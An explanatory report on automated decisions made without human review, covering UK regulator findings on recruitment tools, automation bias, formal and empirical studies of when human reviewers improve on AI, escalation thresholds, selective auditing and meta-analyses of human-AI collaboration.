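# Automated decisions without human review: when people accept them and what goes wrong

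## What it means to take people out of a decision

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person judging the case. Software now makes such decisions in hiring, lending, welfare and parts of medicine. Organisations adopt it because it is fast and handles many cases in the same way, but this also means that one design mistake can affect many people.

Researchers ask whether decisions become more accurate without people, whether those affected accept the result, whether anyone finds and corrects the errors, and who is responsible for them. The answers depend heavily on which human step was removed. A lender may call its process fully automated but still have staff handle the difficult cases. At an employer that says it reviews every application, a manager may read only the most promising ones.

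### One job application, from data to appeal

Hiring is a useful case because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has looked at it closely. Its *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose one application comes from a school-leaver with no work history.

A job applicant begins with yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. Recruiters call these "kill questions" because the wrong answer ends the application at once. She then supplies data about herself through an assessment, which might be a behavioural game, written answers to interview questions, or a video interview that software transcribes. Nobody at the company needs to be present for either step.

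Software turns a job applicant's data into a score for "fit". A recruiter influenced that score by choosing how much weight to give traits such as adaptability, but made that choice before she applied and knew nothing about her.

A score has no effect until there is a cut-off. With 100 applicants for each role, 99 must be rejected at some stage, and employers tend to use scoring tools early, before applicants meet anyone. A person may set the cut-off in advance, or a manager may read down the ranking until there are enough names for the next round, so that the cut-off is wherever the manager stopped.

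The next step is the decision itself, the last chance for a person to judge the applicant's case before the result takes effect. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision, one made by a manager and the other by software.

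If our applicant is rated red, she receives a notice, often an automatic email. It may not mention that software scored her, or how to ask for a person to review the decision. In the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, one employer's privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated".

An appeal is the last point at which a person can intervene in an automated decision. One employer told candidates they had a right to human intervention but had no method for handling the requests. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested decisions. The ICO could not explain why. Two plausible reasons are that notices are vague and that people competing with 99 others for a job expect to be turned down.

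### Four degrees of human involvement

The same application could pass through any of these arrangements:

- A person approves every case. This is the "human in the loop": software advises, and nothing takes effect until a person has made or approved the decision.
- A person supervises and can intervene. The software decides, while someone watches its output and can stop it or change a result. The transfer of a case from the software to a person, whether the system or the supervisor triggers it, is an escalation.
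- A person reviews on appeal. The decision takes effect, and somebody looks at it only if the affected person objects.
- No person reviews the case at any stage.

Human approval of every case is only nominal review if the approver lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. The ICO's test is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The distinction matters in UK law, which attaches safeguards to solely automated decisions with significant effects.

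The regulator, the ICO, applies the test strictly in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Occasional spot checks do not meet it, because some decisions go unchecked. Review on appeal does not meet it either. For example, a bank is making solely automated decisions if it sets credit limits by algorithm and staff look only when a customer challenges the outcome. Designing the system also does not count as involvement in its decisions.

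*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes many of the difficulties of supervising automated systems. Supervisors often assume that the system will hand over unusual cases, but a system without an explicit mechanism for this may carry on even when its uncertainty is high. Organisations with too many cases to watch may review a sample instead, but they then find errors after the harm has happened, and people outside the sample get no check at all. The EDPS also repeats a point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that the organisation installs the machine because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly.

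The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the algorithm's recommendation, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to prevent harm.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

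Reviewers' intentions are harder to observe than their workloads. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made human resources and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system not designed to do so. The researchers found no tendency to favor the fair recommendations, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which more time for review would not have changed.

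### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. A qualified and conscientious reviewer can therefore still add little.

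This also makes agreement between people and software hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that the recommendations were nearly always right or that the officers had stopped questioning them.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's decision over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. It can lead a reviewer to reject sound advice, or an applicant to resent a decision that she would have accepted from a manager.

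Two further terms describe the result when people and AI work together. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together perform better than either alone. For example, a recruiter might assess 60% of candidates correctly, software 75%, and the recruiter using the software 70%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the software improves the recruiter's accuracy but the employer would get more accurate decisions by using the software alone.

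The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that a combination of human and machine is inherently better than either alone. It quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid can give "the worst of both worlds", with people slowing the algorithm down and their bias making its decisions inconsistent. A combination can outperform either alone, depending on the task and on what the person knows.

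### Rules, scores and agents

The word "automated" also covers three rather different technologies.

A fixed rule applies a condition that a person has already chosen. Examples are the kill question and a shop's refusal of certain payment cards. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a decision by the system, because the software evaluates nothing. The EDPS uses a broader definition that includes predefined rules. The broader definition is more useful for studying errors because it covers cases such as an applicant who misreads the question about her right to work and is rejected without anyone looking at her case.

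A statistical score estimates something that the organisation cannot observe directly, such as whether an applicant will do well or a borrower will repay. Wherever the organisation sets the threshold, some people will end up on the wrong side of it. It is usually harder to show that a score was wrong about one person than to show that someone misapplied a rule.

AI agents are the newest of the three. The ICO defines an agent as a system built on a large language model, with access to tools and memory and some autonomy in using them to complete a task (reproduced in the National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI*, 2026). In hiring, an agent might read a CV, look up a qualification, question the candidate by chat and then offer or refuse an interview. A manager may have no single score or threshold to inspect.

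The ICO wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, according to the Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), a law-firm account of the regulator's October 2026 call for evidence. A person who contributes at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningfully involved in the outcome. Evidence about one technology may not apply to another, and much of the older research concerns rules and scores.

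### What the Information Commissioner found among employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from over 30 employers that spoke to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools supported decisions that managers made. The evidence indicated that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Overall, the ICO concludes a little more cautiously that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely" relying on such decisions.

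Human review was weakest when candidates were rejected. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates. This is not very surprising, because employers buy the tools to save labour, and reading 10,000 sets of answers would cancel out the saving.

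Employers that did not realise they were automating decisions had not put the required safeguards in place, so the candidates who received the least human attention also had no clear way to ask for more. Two employers did offer human review of recruitment decisions, but as a general way to settle disputes. The ICO now expects employers either to provide the safeguards or to make sure a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate.

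The study was a voluntary exercise, not an audit, and firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, so it can't be used to estimate how many UK employers have the problem. The ICO also looked at processes rather than outcomes, so the study does not show whether the software rejected anyone a careful manager would have hired.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued a formal warning to a company that planned to score and rank CVs with AI, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*. The company called the software a support tool and said a human would make every final decision. The AEPD noted that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion.

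### How common unreviewed decisions are

In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, rising to 10% of large firms, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. These figures look low. The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement, but its recruitment study suggests another explanation, that some businesses automate decisions without realising it.

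*AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey from the UK's technology department (DSIT), has the same weakness. Among UK businesses that had adopted AI, 84% reported checking its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The respondents were the people responsible for technology in each firm, who can report that checking is the policy but may not know whether busy managers do it. The question also covered AI in general, and most uses of AI don't involve making decisions about people.

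The figure was much higher when Zinc, a company that sells background checks, asked a narrower question. In its survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals, cited by the ICO, 37% reported automating rejections entirely. A vendor's survey deserves some caution, but this one covered rejections, the step where the ICO found problems.

In finance, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* puts the fully autonomous share at 2% of all AI uses, while the ICO puts it at 2% of the uses that involve automated decisions. The share is small either way, but it counts uses of AI, and a single use may decide a handful of cases or millions.

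### What each kind of evidence can show

An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Courts and lenders also see results for only some of their decisions. This problem, called selective outcomes, is one reason research on automated decisions draws on so many kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
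|---|---|---|
| Formal models | When human review should help or hurt, given stated assumptions | Whether real reviewers fit the assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether AI advice causes a change in accuracy, on cases with known answers | How staff behave under a real workload, with their jobs at stake |
| Records of overrides | How often staff depart from the algorithm in real work | Whether they were right, where outcomes are selective |
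| Company trials | Effects on real customers or applicants, most reliably under random assignment | Effects that the company did not measure or publish |
| Medical pilots | Accuracy and safety with real patients under close supervision | Rare harms, or performance after the supervision relaxes |
| Acceptance studies | Which decisions people call fair, and what changes their minds | What they do when a real decision goes against them, if the study used imagined cases |
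| Official inquiries | How a particular failure happened, from documents and testimony | How often similar systems work well, since inquiries usually follow failures |
| Appeal records | The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse | The error rate among people who never appealed |
| Legal rulings | Who must answer for a decision, and what the law required in that case | How common the problem is, or whether a different process would be more accurate |

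## When a human reviewer can improve on the machine

The best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, because it takes no account of broken legs. "Broken-leg case" is now the usual name for any case in which a person knows a fact that makes a usually reliable algorithm wrong.

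Meehl himself mostly favoured the formula. A reviewer who is free to make exceptions will also make bad ones, and good and bad exceptions are hard to tell apart at the time. A recruiter who knows that an applicant sat her exams while seriously ill has a good reason to override the formula, but one who just has a good feeling about her may have noticed something real or may have imagined it.

### Counting good and bad exceptions

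Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show how to count both the AI errors a reviewer corrects and the correct AI answers a reviewer rejects. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. The code 101 means that only the AI was wrong, so the reviewer corrected its error. The code 010 means that only the AI was right, so the reviewer rejected a correct answer.

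Two conditions follow:

- Human Correction holds when Pr(101) > Pr(010). When reviewers stand by their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic Correction holds when Pr(011) > Pr(100). When reviewers give up their own answer for the AI's, the change helps more often than it hurts.

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The final decision can then differ from the AI's only where the reviewer stood by a different answer. Each 101 is a gain over the AI and each 010 is a loss, so the final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy is Pr(101) − Pr(010). By the same reasoning, the final accuracy minus the person's own accuracy is Pr(011) − Pr(100). Synergy means that the final decisions are more accurate than both the AI's and the person's own, so both differences must be positive.

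If the AI is already more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough for the combination to outperform both, because a combination that beats the AI must also beat the person. For broken-leg cases, where the reviewer knows a decisive fact missing from the AI's data, to improve accuracy, reviewers must correctly identify them more often than they mistake ordinary cases for them.

### Seven clinical datasets

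Campagner and colleagues applied the test to seven existing studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI system and two used a real one.

| Study | AI system | Clinician's first answer right | AI right | Final decision right | AI errors rescued (101) | Correct AI answers rejected (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
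| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

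The knee MRI study contains 1,548 judgments by 12 radiologists. They disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. They were right in 202 of those 440 cases and wrong in the other 238. They changed their minds only 67 times, 46 for the better and 21 for the worse. The AI therefore made the radiologists slightly more accurate than they had been alone, which is augmentation, but the AI alone would have been right more often than the radiologists were with its help.

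In the colorectal study, by contrast, the human reviewers improved on the AI. Its 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips with 80% accuracy when they had the AI's answer, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. When they kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. They also changed their minds far more readily than the radiologists did, 827 times for the better and 540 times for the worse.

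Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, consistent with its reputation in the wider laboratory literature as hard to achieve. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, but Human Correction held only in the three with synergy. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy and in none of the three with it.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI system discourages people from stepping in, so they stop catching the errors it still makes. The counts support the pattern better than they support this explanation. In all four failures, the clinicians kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements, so they seem to have overruled a more accurate AI too often rather than deferred to it too much. The better the AI is, the larger the share of disagreements in which it is right, and the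 more accuracy a reviewer loses by standing firm out of habit.

The data don't show which explanation is correct. The studies differed in specialty, clinicians and type of image as well as in the strength of the AI. Both studies with a real AI system showed synergy and all four failures used a simulated one, so the simulation may have played some part. The clinicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Many reviewers at work, like the hiring manager with a list of red, amber and green candidates, see the software's answer first.

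The spinal X-ray study had by far the biggest gain, around 9 percentage points, even though the clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. They were wrong to do so 16 times and right 10 times. Campagner and colleagues show that synergy is still possible as long as the gains from both kinds of correction exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers. But the X-ray study had only 288 judgments, making it much smaller than the other six, so 9 points is probably not a gain to rely on.

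### When agreement misleads the reviewer

Agreement with the software can also mislead a reviewer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises the alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both raise it based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

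Now suppose the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray in the same way. The second alarm adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues model a person who combines her own estimate of an unknown quantity with an AI's. The person and the AI each have some clues from a common pool, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She weights each estimate by its quality but doesn't account for the overlap, so she counts the shared clues twice.

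Quality in this model means precision, which is the inverse of the variance of an estimate's errors. It is not the percentage of answers that are right. Write p for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h for the person's precision and a for the AI's. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

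The first term in the last line is the error that the person would achieve if the two sets of clues really were separate. The second term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the last two lines, the AI does better alone than with the person once

2λa(p + a) > h(p + h + a).

The value of a at which this becomes true is the automation threshold. Greater overlap makes the left side bigger, so the threshold falls.

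Suppose p and h both equal 1. With an overlap of 25%, the AI must be about 2.6 times as precise as the person before it does better without her. With an overlap of 45%, it must be about 1.5 times as precise, and with 67%, 1.1 times. Above 75%, the person with AI is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than she is, and then the AI should decide alone.

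Advice from a weak enough AI can also make a person's judgments worse than they would be without it. This happens when the overlap exceeds one half, because double counting the shared clues harms her judgments more than the few new clues help. At 67% overlap, the advice does net harm until the AI is about 68% as precise as she is.

The automation threshold exists only because people make this mistake. Someone who allowed properly for the overlap would always do at least as well with the AI as the AI would alone, however good it became. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, AI alone will eventually outperform people using AI. Training could raise the threshold, as could a display that separates what is new in the AI's advice from what the reviewer already knows. A more capable model that draws on the same sources would not reduce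 the overlap, because it would pick up new and redundant information in much the same proportions.

Some evidence suggests that real experts behave like this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Confident predictions made the diagnoses better, while uncertain ones made them worse. Their answers suggest that the radiologists treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came partly from the same image.

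That is good support for the model's main assumption but not for the whole model, because the radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, a mistake the model leaves out. Clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they could make good use of knowledge that the AI lacked. Given how they combined the AI's predictions with their own information, it was usually best for either the radiologist or the AI to decide a case alone, and only rarely for the radiologist to decide with the AI's help.

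### When review is worth its cost

Accuracy isn't the only consideration, because review takes time and some errors are expensive. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, puts these together. Human review of an automated decision pays when

e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·L

where:

- e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
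- f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses
- L is the loss from a wrong decision
- c is the cost of reviewing one case.

The left side is the average benefit of review per case. The right side is the staff time review takes and the new mistakes it introduces.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 4% of correct decisions, a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £5. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, review saves £30 per case by correcting errors but costs £43, including the cost of wrong reversals. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, review saves £120 per case and costs £37. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 7%.

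Most of the cost of review comes from correct decisions that the reviewer reverses, rather than from her time. At a 5% error rate, those reversals account for £38 of the £43. Even if she worked for nothing, review would lose money whenever the system's error rate was below 6.25%. A reviewer who catches most errors and wrongly reverses only one correct decision in 25 still does harm if the system is accurate enough, because there are so many correct decisions for her to reverse.

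The clinical data fit the same rule. The knee radiologists ended up with the right answer in 66% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but with the wrong answer in 20% of the cases it got right. For the colorectal endoscopists, the figures were 42% and 5.5%. An organisation that judged its reviewers only by the errors they caught would have preferred the radiologists, but if all errors cost the same, the radiologists' review would not have been worthwhile even if it were free. The endoscopists' review would have been worth up to about £73 a case if each error cost £1,000.

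These shares are difficult to measure where outcomes are selective, as they are for judges who override risk scores.

The rule also simplifies in two important ways. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although wrongly refusing someone treatment may be much worse than wrongly offering it. It also treats d and f as fixed, when they depend on the workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a fleet of AI agents that write software can increase its output until reviewers skim, queues stall or the team weakens the check. The same number of staff may catch no more errors when told to review everything than when told to review less.

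### Choosing which cases to escalate

An organisation can avoid much of this cost by letting the system decide the easy cases and sending the rest to a human reviewer. It needs a way to identify doubtful answers before anyone has checked them, usually a confidence score. The score may be a probability the model outputs that its answer is right, a measure of how often its answers agree over several runs, or a grade from a second model.

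The organisation then sets a confidence threshold and sends cases below it to a person. The cost rule can supply the threshold if e now means the chance that the particular answer is wrong. With the figures above, a person should see any case where that chance is more than about 7%. The principle of weighing the cost of an error against the cost of escalating goes back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of an automated judge that passes doubtful items to a stronger model.

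*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) concludes that higher stakes justify more escalation in a system that sorts legal cases. This is normally true, but the reviewer's own mistakes set a limit. In the worked example, escalating a case with less than a 6.25% chance of error is not justified however large the loss per error, because the loss from the reviewer's mistakes grows at the same rate. The legal study also warns that escalation can shift errors between groups of applicants. An organisation that looks only at total accuracy would miss this.

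A fact-checking experiment provides a fairly direct test of sending only some cases to human reviewers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, sometimes showing them an AI system's estimate of the probability. When the system was very confident, participants who saw its estimate were less accurate than the system alone, because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the system was confident and give people the rest.

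The researchers predicted the accuracy of five policies from a first round of the experiment and then tested them in a second. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Selective escalation was more accurate than full automation, so the participants did improve on the AI alone. Showing them the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate gave them little useful information.

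That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In a 2026 revision, the researchers used the participants' accuracy from the original experiment to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would still send a substantial share of cases to people, though far fewer than before, and its advantage over full automation would become negligible. The participants were laypeople classifying factual statements as true or false, a task in which people seldom know relevant facts that the software does not, so the result may not carry over to reviewers who do.

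The success of escalation also depends on who receives the case. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the stronger model was GPT-6, which corrected 60 of the first judge's 75 errors on one benchmark. But GPT-6 got 24 items wrong, including 9 that the first judge had right. Both judges failed on the other 15, so even a perfect choice between the two would have left those errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, therefore assesses the whole arrangement by the actual results of its review process, instead of treating every escalated case as solved.

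Reviewers can check just part of an escalated case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses the example of peer review, in which an AI system rates a scientific paper on factors such as novelty, soundness and clarity. A human expert then checks only the factors where her view would most improve the final prediction, within a fixed amount of time.

An organisation faces a similar problem when it must divide a fixed amount of checking among many tasks. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study a company that predicts survey answers with AI and pays for a limited number of human answers to correct them. The ideal number of human answers for each question is proportional to the square root of w·A/c, where w is the question's importance, A is the variation in human answers that the AI doesn't explain and c is the cost of one human answer. If two questions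 have the same importance and cost, but one has four times as much unexplained variation, it should get twice as many human answers.

The company doesn't know A in advance, so the method learns it from the answers as they arrive. The method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey of over 2,000 people. Both results concern averages across a population, where errors can cancel out, but when software wrongly rejects an applicant, no other error makes up for it.

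### Confident errors

A confidence threshold fails when the system is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach a person. In Meehl's example, the formula's 90% came from facts about the professor that did not change when he broke his leg, so it would still have given 90%. The threshold would have kept the case from anyone who knew about the accident.

Asking several models does not fully solve this. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a system in which three models decide how to settle bets on real events, and examines whether a split vote or low confidence can identify the questions that need a person. It lists shared bias as one type of failure. Models with the same bias can all give the same wrong answer, so their agreement does not confirm that the answer is right.

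Random spot checks are a better safeguard. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose that a person review every case below the confidence threshold and a small random share of the cases above it. The threshold then changes with each error the reviewer finds. Suppose the organisation spot-checks 5% of confident cases and wants no more than 10% of the AI's errors to escape review. An error found in a case below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly. An error found by a spot check stands for about 20 errors in confident cases, most of which nobody reviewed, so it raises the threshold by far more (170 times as much in this example).

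Over a long enough run, this keeps the share of escaped errors close to the target even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more cases have to be reviewed. Random review that ignored the scores would have to cover 90% of all cases to meet the same target.

Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on tasks that included screening language models' responses to harmful requests. On one set of 7,040 responses, the methods let through close to the target share of errors. On another set of 1,361, which included prompts designed to fool automated judges, two of the three methods let through slightly more than the target.

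The guarantee assumes that the reviewer is always right, which the knee radiologists certainly were not. It is also weak when errors are rare. If a system makes one confident error in 10,000 cases and staff spot-check 1% of all cases, they will find about one such error per million cases, and the other 99 or so will already have taken effect. A reviewer who sees only the file the software used will also miss any fact not in it.

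## Laboratory comparisons of people, AI and both together

Most laboratory experiments give the person the same information as the software, so they rarely test broken-leg cases. But they can measure how well people and AI each do alone and how well they do together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and both together performed. Many had several conditions or performance measures, so the analysis covers 370 results, or effect sizes.

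Researchers can't simply average scores for accuracy, speed and quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 percentage points.

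On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which is called augmentation (g = 0.64, which would be about 6 points in that example). But there was no synergy, because they did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23, which would be about 2 points).

| Results included | Effect sizes | Combination compared with people alone (g) | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
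|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | +0.19 |

People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

These figures don't mean that removing people generally makes decisions more accurate. An organisation considering ending human review needs to compare the combination with the AI alone, whether or not the AI outperforms people. The combination did slightly better than the AI alone (g = 0.30), although the 95% confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. In about a third of the results, people outperformed the AI, and leaving the task to the AI would have greatly reduced accuracy.

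### Fake reviews and bird photographs

In one of the pooled studies, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, not much better than guessing. People who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. A website that wanted the most accurate decisions would have done better to use the AI alone.

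The researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the three accuracy figures can't confirm it. The participants and the AI may also have made mistakes on different birds, which would have let the participants correct more of the AI's errors.

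The evidence on decision and creation tasks is weaker. In a decision task, participants choose from a set of options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit collaboration because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, was not. Hiring, lending and benefits decisions are decision tasks, for which the average effect was negative.

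### How far the 2024 result generalises

In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore mostly tests this human-in-the-loop arrangement and provides little evidence about supervision, escalation or review on appeal.

Over 40% of the effect sizes came from experiments with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They had no career at stake and often no training in the task. This may matter less than it seems, since the average effect size was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

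The age of the AI is a bigger problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of the experiments used simple classifiers and came before today's leading language models. Some of them used no AI, and the researchers made up its answers. The losses were concentrated among the simpler models, where the average was −0.59, compared with −0.02 for deep learning systems.

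Results also varied widely. In 140 of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together outperformed whichever of the two did better alone. An employer therefore couldn't use the average to predict how well its own staff and software would perform together.

The yearly averages rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the later studies show no overall effect in either direction. The rise may reflect better-designed collaborations, but it may also reflect how strong the AI was relative to the people. In the 2020 studies, the combinations did much better than people alone and slightly worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the AI was usually stronger. In 2022 and 2023, the combinations beat the AI by roughly as much as they beat people, so people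 and AI were probably more evenly matched.

### What the referees objected to

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee raised a more basic objection, arguing that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare, serious errors, and that a comparison of average performance misses this. In software, for example, an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can be crippling.

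In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that account for how serious different errors are. They also argued that augmentation is a suitable measure where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. They mostly conceded the point, and the pooled results still don't show whether human reviewers catch the rare errors that matter most.

The same referee doubted that collaboration could raise average performance when one partner is clearly stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues answered with a list of experiments that had found synergy. Another referee thought the first version was too narrow because it covered only 25 papers from one year, and the team expanded it to 74.

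The term "augmentation" also came out of this exchange. The paper had used the term "weak synergy" instead, until a referee pointed out that Google and Word also help people do better than they would alone, and that nobody would call that synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 estimate may be too high. They found no sign of it in the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

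### Experiments with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The improvement seen in 2022 and 2023 did not continue, although the two analyses selected their studies differently.

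Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can show that AI helps people but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

AI agents did almost all of the analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model found no wrong figures in another 30. These samples are fairly small for a dataset of this size. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review is slow, it probably covers few experiments with the newest models.

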